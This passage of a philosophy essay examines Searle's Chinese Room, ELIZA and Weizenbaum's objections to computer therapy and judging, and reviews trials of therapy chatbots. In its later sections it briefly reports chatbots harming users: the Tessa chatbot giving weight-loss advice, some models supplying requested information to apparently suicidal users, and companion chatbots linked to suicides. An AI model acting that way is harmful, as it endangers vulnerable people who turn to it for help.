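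Searle imagined himself locked in a room, doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the first batch is a script, the second a story and the third a list of questions about the story. The symbols he hands back are the answers, and the rules are the program. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

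The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he knows the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about. Since the computer has nothing that he lacks except speed, Searle concluded that running the program would not make the computer understand Chinese either.

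Other writers had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a chess program that Turing wrote in the 1940s for a person to carry out on paper. The person did not need to know that the symbols were chess moves. In a Soviet short story of 1961, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

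### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meanings. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
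4. Therefore running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

Almost everybody accepts the second premise, and most of the dispute is about the third. Searle wrote that at one level it is true by definition, since form and meaning are different. But a definition cannot settle what happens in a running computer, which is a physical machine as well as a set of symbols. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

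Searle answered that the same program can run on silicon chips, beer cans or water pipes, so the physical properties of any one machine are irrelevant to what the program contributes. But all those machines share a physical pattern in how their states cause one another. *Functionalists* hold that a mental state is defined by its place in such a pattern, whatever it is made of. If they are right, running the program could be enough for understanding, and the third premise would be false of running programs. Searle needs the Chinese Room to show that the pattern is not enough, so his critics concentrated on the room.

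### The man and the whole system

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, his notes and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

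This answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that part of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though the person cannot. The philosopher David Cole imagined asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle. If the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to a different mind, whose memories and opinions come from the program. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that this mind does not exist.

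Searle thought that replies of this kind beg the question, because the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the Chinese answers are good, and he was disputing whether good answers are enough. He added that a stomach also processes information under some description, so by the same reasoning stomachs might have minds. He is right that his critics have not shown that the system understands, but they have shown that the man's ignorance does not prove that it doesn't. The room therefore does not give the third premise the support it was meant to.

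Searle also relied on how absurd it seems that a man and some pieces of paper could together understand Chinese. People who find this absurd may be picturing far too small a room. A language model with ten billion connections does roughly ten billion multiplications for each word it produces. A man doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years for each word. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to somebody who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is much too low for people to see them.

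### A robot with a camera

Other critics accepted that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and proposed putting it in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Like Dreyfus, they thought a body might supply what was missing. Searle replied that they had conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the legs. He does not know this, and all he receives is more symbols.

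The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that a man shuffling symbols might be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, and that it does not follow that every link would fail. Many philosophers now believe that words and thoughts get their meaning partly from such links. On one theory, an internal state represents kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way, even if nobody inside the system knows about the connection. Searle never accepted theories of this kind. If one of them is correct, the third premise is still true, because formal manipulation *by itself* does not produce meaning. But the premise would not rule out meaning in a computer that has the right connections to its surroundings.

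Language models have changed this part of the debate, because some philosophers think the models' words may be connected to the world even without a camera. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes an argument based on Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, a person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to Aristotle. Language models learn from text by people who belong to such chains, so the models' words might refer to things in the same way. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers have responded by dropping this requirement.

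Even if the new work is right, it shows only that the word "hamburger" in a model's output refers to hamburgers. The same word in a printed book also refers to hamburgers, though the book understands nothing. Searle could accept all of this, because he never denied that the symbols leaving the room mean something to Chinese readers. The new work weakens the case that a computer needs a body for its words to refer to things, but it leaves open whether the computer understands those words.

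### A simulated brain

Suppose instead that the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. It would be odd to say that the speaker understands the story but the simulation does not, when the same things happen in both. Searle imagined a man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each connection in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle thought that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the two together would understand Chinese. In his view, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

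But an artificial heart, unlike simulated rain, does what the original does. It pumps blood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it is a simulation of a heart or simply a heart made of different material. If understanding depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, then reproducing that organisation reproduces the understanding. If it depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, as digestion depends on the chemistry of the stomach, then reproducing the organisation isn't enough. The water-pipe example doesn't settle which is true, because it rests only on people's sense that plumbing doesn't think.

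The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle's view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking as before. Pylyshyn thought Searle would have to say that at some point the person stopped meaning anything by the words, though neither the person's friends nor, apparently, the person could tell when. Searle could avoid this by supposing that the chips have the same causal powers as the cells, since he regarded it as an open question whether silicon could support thought. But he never specified what those powers are, which makes it hard to judge whether running a program could supply them.

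The Churchlands thought the room used the wrong kind of program and that a network modelled on the brain might do better. Searle replied by replacing the room with a "Chinese gym", full of English speakers who know no Chinese and who each do the work of one unit in the network. He added that a single man could do the same calculations one after another, so the original argument also covers neural networks. The move from hand-written rules to trained networks, which answered much of Dreyfus's criticism, therefore makes no difference to Searle's case.

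### Other minds

Another reply is that people judge whether others understand only by how they behave, so they should judge a computer the same way. Searle answered that the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. Behaviour may be good evidence of understanding without being the same thing. He also thought that people rely on more than behaviour. They attribute thoughts to dogs partly because dogs have eyes, noses and skin like their own, and they would stop attributing thoughts to a robot once they learned that a formal program produced its behaviour.

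This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that understanding just *is* behaving in a certain way. It is less convincing as a guide to unfamiliar cases. If visitors from another planet spoke fluent English but had nothing like a human nervous system, Searle's view would offer little help in finding out whether they understood it. Some critics add that evolution selects for behaviour, so it could not have favoured real understanding over a perfect imitation. But evolution can only select among the mechanisms that arise. Understanding may be how brains came to produce intelligent behaviour, even if a machine could produce it another way.

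When Searle wrote, the machine in this reply was imaginary. As late as 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room as useless because a program that could pass Turing's test was science fiction. Language models have since passed short versions of the test, so what to conclude from such behaviour is now a practical question. Rapaport notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that people still disagree about whether the models have really passed the test, and that some who think they have passed deny that this makes the models intelligent.

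Millière and Buckner distinguish a system's performance on a task from its underlying competence. A model may answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data, then fail when somebody changes the wording slightly. Researchers can detect this by asking new questions and examining how the model arrives at its answers. Searle had a different distinction in mind. The man in the room can answer any question in any wording because his rules are good enough. He has all the competence that new questions could reveal, but Searle would still say that he understands nothing.

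### Why test results do not settle it

Searle insisted that his argument did not depend on the state of technology. He was not predicting that a translation program would make mistakes, so mistakes would not support his argument and perfect translations would not refute it. A program's success in conversation therefore cannot undermine the argument on its own, although the newsletter Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* declares the Chinese Room "fatally undermined by large language models".

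A better theory of meaning could help resolve the disagreement with Searle, but a higher score on a language test would not, because the disagreement is about what meaning is. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many philosophers place on representation: an internal state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Many add that the state must have acquired this role through a history such as evolution or learning, so that it can also be wrong. Researchers can test for the first two conditions, as they did with the network trained on Othello moves. If such conditions are enough for meaning, a suitably trained program could have it. Searle would have denied that they are enough, because he came to hold that meaning requires states that are at least potentially conscious.

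Searle's Chinese Room argument assumes that the machine succeeds at its task, so it can't show that a machine will fail at one. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a translation program needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes, and Searle's argument gives no reason to expect any. Armstrong and colleagues drew some testable predictions from the intuitions behind the argument, mostly criticisms of the AI work of the time. But those predictions need their own evidence, because Searle's conclusion would stand even if they all failed.

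### Winograd's change of mind

Terry Winograd, after whom Levesque later named his pronoun test, did make claims about performance. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world and answered questions about what it had done. Searle named it, along with Weizenbaum's ELIZA, as one of the programs his argument covered. Winograd later became a critic of the approach he had helped to make famous. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) drew on Heidegger, as Dreyfus had, to argue that a program cannot take account of any feature of a situation that its programmer did not allow for.

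In one of Winograd and Flores's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is some in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. A rule that "water" means drinking water would need exceptions, just as Dreyfus had said of rules for the word "pen". Winograd and Flores predicted that programs built in this way would go wrong in situations their designers had not foreseen. The behavior of SHRDLU's successors could confirm or refute that prediction, but even a program that always gave the thirsty person the right answer would not affect Searle's argument.

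## Weizenbaum's objections to handing human tasks to computers

Weizenbaum agreed with Searle that ELIZA understood nothing. He had written the program at MIT between 1964 and 1966, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts, and he knew how simple it was. But many people treated it as if it understood, which troubled him for the rest of his life. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is mainly about which tasks people should give to computers, regardless of what computers turn out to be able to do.

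### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA carried on a typed conversation by rearranging the user's words. The rules for a conversation were in a separate file called a script (Weizenbaum 1966). The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting back what they said.

The program first looks for keywords in the user's sentence. Each keyword has a list of *decomposition rules*, which are patterns that cut a sentence into numbered pieces. Each decomposition rule has a list of *reassembly rules*, which are templates for building a reply out of those pieces. Suppose that a user types "You are very helpful", in which the only keyword is "you":

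```
Sentence typed:    You are very helpful
After swapping:    I are very helpful
Pattern 1:         (anything) I remind you of (anything)   no match
Pattern 2:         (anything) I are (anything)             match
Pieces:            1 = nothing   2 = I   3 = are   4 = very helpful
Template:          What makes you think I am [piece 4]
Reply:             What makes you think I am very helpful
```

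The program swaps "you" for "I" because the reply will come from the other side of the conversation. The bad grammar does not matter, since the user never sees that line. The next time a sentence fits the second pattern, the program uses another template, "Does it please you to believe I am", so it does not repeat itself until the templates run out. It would process "You are very purple" the same way.

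Some keywords outrank others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and the script ranks "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody often have somebody in mind. The program therefore prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark that contained the word "my".

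Weizenbaum's sample conversation shows how effective this last trick can be. Early on, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, after a remark about her father, she types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program found no keyword in "Bullies" and used a stored sentence, but the reply looks like a shrewd guess about the boyfriend.

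Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The user supplies the intelligence the program lacks. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study this interpretation and misinterpretation, not to invent the chatbot. Weizenbaum had already published an article in 1962 on a program for the board game gomoku, titled "How to make a computer *appear* intelligent".

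The 1966 paper has little of the later book's hostility. Weizenbaum noted how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgement, and added, "A certain danger lurks there." But he also planned a better ELIZA. It would remember what users told it, so that if a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, it could infer that he was widowed or divorced. It would also reveal what it had failed to understand instead of hiding it. He hoped it would be an interesting and even useful conversation partner.

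### The reactions that alarmed him

Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but Weizenbaum was more disturbed by people who knew it was a program. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells the most famous story, about his secretary. She had seen him create the program, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. He also wrote that when he suggested recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

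The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists two other reactions that shocked him. Therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. Angus (1979) points out in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum had argued no general solution was possible, because the meaning of everyday speech depends so much on context. Weizenbaum had picked the therapist's role precisely to avoid giving the program any knowledge of the world.

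Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), objects that Weizenbaum never gave evidence for this. The secretary's request for privacy is poor evidence, because people who know that a diary is only paper still don't want an employer to read over their shoulder while they write in it. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, questioned whether ELIZA's users were really confused, since many might have found the exchange useful while knowing that they were, at best, talking to themselves.

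### An intelligence alien to human concerns

Weizenbaum wrote, "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could attain, at least in principle. But he claimed that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*).

Weizenbaum argued that people and computers are not *socialised* in the same way. He used "socialisation" to mean acquiring knowledge through experience of the world. A child learns about shame, comfort and loss by being small and dependent among other people. Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might also learn from experience, but he thought its experience would have to differ from a person's, so some human affairs would always be foreign to it.

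One of his examples was the question "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" He granted that a program like Schank's might represent what the sentence means. He found it hard to see how the program could understand it as a shy young man's desperate longing for love, though he added that this was not an argument for impossibility. Language models can now explain that a dinner invitation may carry such a meaning, and can suggest a kind way to decline. The example now counts against Weizenbaum if "alien" means unable to recognise what people are trying to convey. He may still be right in the sense that a computer has never longed for anyone, but he would need to show why that matters for a particular task.

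Benjamin Kuipers, a researcher at MIT's AI Laboratory, tried to supply the step missing from Weizenbaum's argument. In *Some Thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's Book* (1976), he accepted that there would inevitably be "an enormous cultural gulf" between people and an intelligent computer. He thought social scientists could determine how much culture a psychiatrist must share with a patient, or a judge with the people in court. He considered a computer unsuitable for these jobs because it would share too little, and he regarded this as a technical judgement, not a moral one. His version of the argument is easier to test than Weizenbaum's. If a computer's patients recovered as well as a psychiatrist's, the gulf would matter less to treatment than Kuipers supposed.

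Lederberg (1976) thought that most of Weizenbaum's case against machine intelligence consisted of repeated assertions of faith, but he found one part persuasive. He wrote that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, "in a word, of having shared love", and that people should hold their human moral leaders to the same standard.

Lederberg also read the book as predicting that computers would never match human creative imagination to any significant degree. John McCarthy, another reviewer, took one of its main points to be that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum protested that he had nowhere set a limit on a computer's reasoning power. He was partly to blame for the confusion, because he had also written that people face problems "no machine could possibly be made to face". The two statements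 are compatible if facing a problem means having it oneself. For example, a program might give better advice about a terminal illness than most doctors do without being able to die of one.

### Deciding and choosing

Even if computers are alien to some human concerns, it does not follow that people should keep them away from those concerns. An outsider can give good advice. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reconstructed the moral argument in his own *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976):

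1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must leave out the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought the first premise was much less simple than Weizenbaum supposed. An election, for example, treats every voter as an anonymous unit, and people want it to. The conclusion also needs a closer link between the premises. A self-help book doesn't understand its reader, but someone who learns from one has not been treated as less than a person. Weizenbaum needed to show that understanding is part of what a person is owed in some tasks. He singled out work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and he thought replacing a person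 in such work was wrong in itself.

Weizenbaum also distinguished *deciding* from *choosing*. A computer decides when it applies rules to data to reach a result. A person who chooses uses judgement, which can weigh considerations that have no common measure, and is responsible for the outcome. The explanation of a computer's result ends with the rules and data it was given, whereas a person who is repeatedly asked for reasons may eventually have to answer, "Because I chose to."

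Legal judgement was one of Weizenbaum's main examples. McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and might get some of them right, but he thought they would do so on grounds that nobody should be willing to accept.

Suppose a program recommends eighteen months in prison for every burglar with two previous convictions. A judge who thinks this unjust in a particular case can impose a different sentence, and must defend it in public. The program's supporters could reply that judges are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and that a more elaborate program could take the unusual facts into account. This is a good answer to the objection that the program will give bad sentences, but it does not address the objection that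 when a court takes away a person's liberty, somebody should be answerable for having chosen to do it.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced a version of this problem in 2016. Eric Loomis appealed his sentence because the judge had seen a computer program's estimate of his risk of reoffending, and the company that sold the program kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let a score determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. In Weizenbaum's terms, the program may decide the score, but the judge must choose the sentence. This protects the defendant only if judges are willing to depart from the score.

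Buchanan proposed something similar for managers and doctors. A competent manager, he wrote, understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. Programmers can help by building programs that show their reasoning and reveal their assumptions. This answers Weizenbaum's worry that people will hide behind programs nobody understands, but doesn't address tasks in which the human relationship is itself the point.

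Only some of Weizenbaum's objections depended on the limits of existing computers. He argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this objection provisional, because it would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer. But he rejected computer psychotherapy as immoral whether or not it was technically feasible.

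### Machines that recognise speech

Weizenbaum also objected to research on speech recognition, although he did not think that typing out what somebody says requires love or wisdom. He put this research in a class of projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", which he thought people should pursue only to meet a pressing human need. The main sponsor was the Defense Department's research agency, which, according to Weizenbaum, saw the work as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. He also expected governments and other large organisations to use the technology to listen to private conversations.

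In his response to McCarthy, Weizenbaum cited a newspaper report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He inferred that only the lack of speech recognition kept telephone calls out of the system. He was right to expect that speech recognition would be used for surveillance. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported on in 2015 showed that the agency had learned to turn recorded calls into rough text that its analysts could search.

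Weizenbaum was wrong about who else would benefit from speech recognition. He assumed that the machines would be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford them. Sarasin observes that Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" as if the room-sized mainframe were the only kind, just as enthusiasts were beginning to imagine personal computers. Ordinary telephones now take dictation, and deaf people use automatic captions. Lederberg's forecast was better because it included both a danger and a benefit. He thought that speech recognition might make large-scale wire-tapping irresistible, and that it might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words.

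Buchanan objected that Weizenbaum's rule would forbid too much, since almost any research interesting enough to apply in the next century would have side effects that nobody could foresee. The novelist Stanisław Lem, whose 1980 review Sarasin describes, thought that Weizenbaum had misidentified the source of the danger. Lem attributed it to the global distribution of power and considered appeals to scientists' consciences a distraction. Although Lem is right that a microphone does not decide whom to spy on, scientists who expect a powerful organisation to misuse an invention have some reason to think about that before they build it.

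### The exchange with McCarthy

McCarthy (1976), who was then at Stanford, circulated a draft review in March. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, so it was hard to tell what Weizenbaum believed. Weizenbaum responded on 16 April, and two days later McCarthy answered him in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. They argued a good deal about the Vietnam War, the Defense Department and academic politics, but made some progress on the main issues.

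McCarthy cited people who are both deaf and blind to counter the claim that computers must be alien because their experience is different. Such people's experience differs enormously from other people's, yet those who overcome their handicaps develop "world-views surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. This is good evidence that two minds can reach similar views from very different experiences. But Weizenbaum could reply, as Dreyfus did about Madeleine, that these people still have human bodies and feelings, which a computer lacks.

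Weizenbaum observed that McCarthy could see no objection to a machine psychotherapist that "cured" people. He replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does the patient terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. They agreed about the operation and differed only on whether to call it a cure. McCarthy's usage has a practical advantage, because under it anyone testing a treatment has to look for damage to the person as well as relief from symptoms.

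Weizenbaum wrote that surgeons who spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew may come to see everybody that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would likewise lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do far too much damage to human culture. He admitted that people might disagree, but he wanted them to understand his belief first.

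McCarthy objected most strongly to Weizenbaum's calling some research obscene. He wanted a definition, and asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty. He feared that once people regarded Colby's work on computer psychiatry as obscene, they would start asking how to stop it. Weizenbaum had said that dangerous views "should be discussed, not suppressed", but he was talking about opinions, and his book did urge scientists to refuse certain kinds of work. Weizenbaum had also asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to halt dangerous research. Buchanan answered that the public and its representatives can't make informed decisions unless scientists give their reasons.

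McCarthy conceded several points. He agreed to drop or rewrite a sentence that linked Weizenbaum's book to the politics of the New Left. McCarthy had also called science the main source of knowledge. When Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew who his own father was, McCarthy narrowed the claim to the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, and admitted that he was not satisfied with this either. He had charged that Weizenbaum would give up on problems unsolved after twenty years. Weizenbaum denied this, and McCarthy acknowledged that passages in the book contradicted the charge. Most importantly, McCarthy said that there was no computer therapist he would support, and that work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better.

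Weizenbaum conceded less. He agreed that psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing, and that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either. He also said he considered the researchers he had attacked often wrong and sometimes irresponsible, but not bad people.

McCarthy proposed a public debate at MIT, with a list of questions. One was whether it is immoral to try to make a program that gives psychiatric treatment, if its makers take medicine's customary precautions for testing effectiveness and side effects. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that McCarthy seemed unwilling to modify his review. He found Buchanan's review deep, and too good to answer without more thought than he had time for. When McCarthy and Weizenbaum clashed again ten years later, McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, referred readers to his old review.

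### Colby's case for a computer therapist

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was the main target of Weizenbaum's attack on computer therapy. The two had once been on good terms. In a 1963 paper quoted by Shrager, Weizenbaum thanked Colby for his "continuing and generous advice and support" with the programming tools that Weizenbaum later used for ELIZA. Colby wrote PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient. According to Leonardo's *The Silicon Shrink* (2025), he hoped psychiatrists could use it to test models of mental illness.

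In 1966 Colby and two colleagues described a therapy program of their own. Hospitals were short of therapists, and the three suggested that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would design and supervise the system, so each could reach many patients at once. Colby and his colleagues thought this was feasible because a therapist could be viewed as an information processor with rules for what to say and when to say it.

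Weizenbaum wondered what therapists must think they are doing if they can describe their work like that. He feared, in Leonardo's summary, that accepting such machines as good enough would turn therapists themselves into information processors. Weizenbaum compared the computer with a good human therapist, whereas Colby compared it with the very little treatment that most patients in a crowded state hospital were getting.

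The book also discusses a troubled man who typed his problems into a computer that answered "yes" or "no" at random. He reportedly thought more clearly as a result and reached some helpful conclusions. Weizenbaum replied that fortune cookies could have done the same, except that the man believed in the computer because it had the prestige of science. He asked whether anybody should encourage people to live on the basis of a fraud. So for him, the fact that a patient felt better could not justify the treatment. Lederberg disagreed. Though sceptical of computer therapy, he thought experiments should determine whether it was useful. He suggested that, since the patient does most of the work in any therapy, a program might help much as a book does.

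### Do patients improve?

Researchers have since carried out the experiments that Lederberg wanted. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial in 2025. It tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

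After eight weeks, the average score of the depressed participants had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. Because people on the waiting list also improved, only about 3.7 points of the Therabot group's improvement seem to be due to Therabot. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also fell further in the Therabot group.

This is fairly good evidence for Colby's claim that a program can help people who would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't show whether a human therapist would have helped more. In another trial published in 2025, 104 Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders received either daily support from a chatbot called Friend or three hours a week with a psychotherapist. Anxiety fell by about a third with the chatbot and by nearly half with the therapist. Kuipers would have expected the therapists to do better, but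 the chatbot did much better than an outsider separated from the patients by an enormous cultural gulf should have done. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

A trial with 540 adults bears on Lederberg's comparison with a book. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at Limbic, a company that makes such software, gave some participants a therapy app that used a language model and others a digital workbook. People used the app more often and for longer, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in the two groups. Conversation evidently kept people interested, though it is less certain that it relieves symptoms more than good written exercises do.

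In the Therabot trial, staff read the conversations, a safeguard that most chatbots lack. They stepped in 28 times, 15 times because they were worried about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. Without such supervision, chatbots can respond badly. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it gave advice on losing weight. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested several language models and commercial therapy chatbots with messages like those of people in a mental health crisis. When a message suggested that the user might be suicidal, some simply supplied the information requested.

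The worst reported cases involve companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or romantic partners rather than as treatment. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, the same name as Weizenbaum's program. In 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after he had been attached for months to a character on the service Character.AI. His mother sued the company, which later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

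Cases like these can't show how common such harm is, or what would have happened without the chatbot. But small trials can't rule it out. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90 per cent chance of including no such case, while a service with a million users would have about a thousand cases.

### What a trial cannot measure

Weizenbaum's objection would still apply even if every patient improved. He predicted that patients of a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. Researchers could test part of this by asking patients how they think of themselves before and after treatment, and whether they felt treated as whole people. The main results from Therabot concern symptoms, so they don't test his prediction.

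The participants also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with a human therapist. McCarthy could have taken this as a sign that they did not feel like objects. Weizenbaum would have compared them to his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, because they felt understood when nobody was there to understand them. A higher or lower score would not settle who was right, because the two men disagree about whether that feeling is worth having when it rests on an illusion.

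In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied a question closer to Weizenbaum's concerns. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and found that those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may just as easily have led to heavy use as resulted from it.

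Weizenbaum's larger claim was about culture, and a randomised trial is the wrong way to test it. A trial compares people who use a chatbot with people who do not. If the spread of computer therapy changed everyone's idea of what a person is, it would change both groups equally, and the difference between them would be zero however large the effect. Surveys that follow attitudes over decades, or compare countries where computer therapy is common with countries where it is rare, would be more informative, though the periods or countries would also differ in many other ways.

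For now, the evidence for such a change is mostly anecdotal. The New Republic quotes OpenAI's head of safety, who wrote after an emotional conversation with ChatGPT that she had felt "heard & warm". She had never tried therapy, "but this is probably it?" Weizenbaum had feared that people would start treating the machine's version as the standard for the human one. If that is happening, it has to be weighed against the relief of people like Colby's hospital patients, who have no therapist to compare the machine with, and a trial can measure only that relief.

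## The argument from failure to impossibility

Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy would stand even if every AI project succeeded. The commonest reason for doubting AI depends on the projects failing. For most of the field's history, anyone could reason as follows:

1. Researchers have tried for decades to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
2. They have failed every time.
3. Therefore nobody can build one.

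This is the argument from failure. It is missing a step between the second line and the third, and people fill the gap in different ways, often without noticing which one they have chosen.

### Four versions

In the *deductive* version, the conclusion is supposed to follow from the record alone. This version is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Adding the premise that whatever people have failed to do for decades is impossible would make it valid, but that premise is false. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, after more than 350 years of failed attempts. In 1968 Papert had mentioned the theorem as something nobody knew to be true or false.

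McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, wrote that anyone who wants to show that something is impossible must prove theorems, as Boltzmann, Gödel and Turing did, and then be careful not to claim more than they have proved. In 1936 Turing proved, without relying on a record of failed attempts, that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Papert commented that people have limits of this kind too.

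In the *inductive* version, critics predict that attempts will go on failing because they always have. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued partly in this way in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. Three years before the end of the century, they wrote that rule-following programs could do better than beginners in many fields but could not rival the experts. They cited Samuel, who feared he was reaching diminishing returns after 35 years of work on checkers. But Chinook, a University of Alberta checkers program, had already become man-machine world champion in 1994, when the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. Chinook searched much further ahead than Samuel's program and had a huge store of solved endgames, so Samuel's difficulties were poor evidence of how well it would do.

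An induction from past failures is only as strong as the resemblance between past attempts and future ones. It would be stronger if researchers had tried many very different methods and all of them had failed at the same point. Even then, it would support only a probabilistic forecast of failure, not the conclusion that success is impossible.

The *explanatory* version of the argument is that a limit in principle best explains the failures. Astronomers reasoned this way when they inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The method requires a fair comparison with other explanations. In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether AI was like an object approaching the speed of light, which becomes ever harder to accelerate, or like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. Both comparisons assume a barrier that more effort of the same kind will never overcome. He left out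 the possibility that the problems were hard and the work had only just begun.

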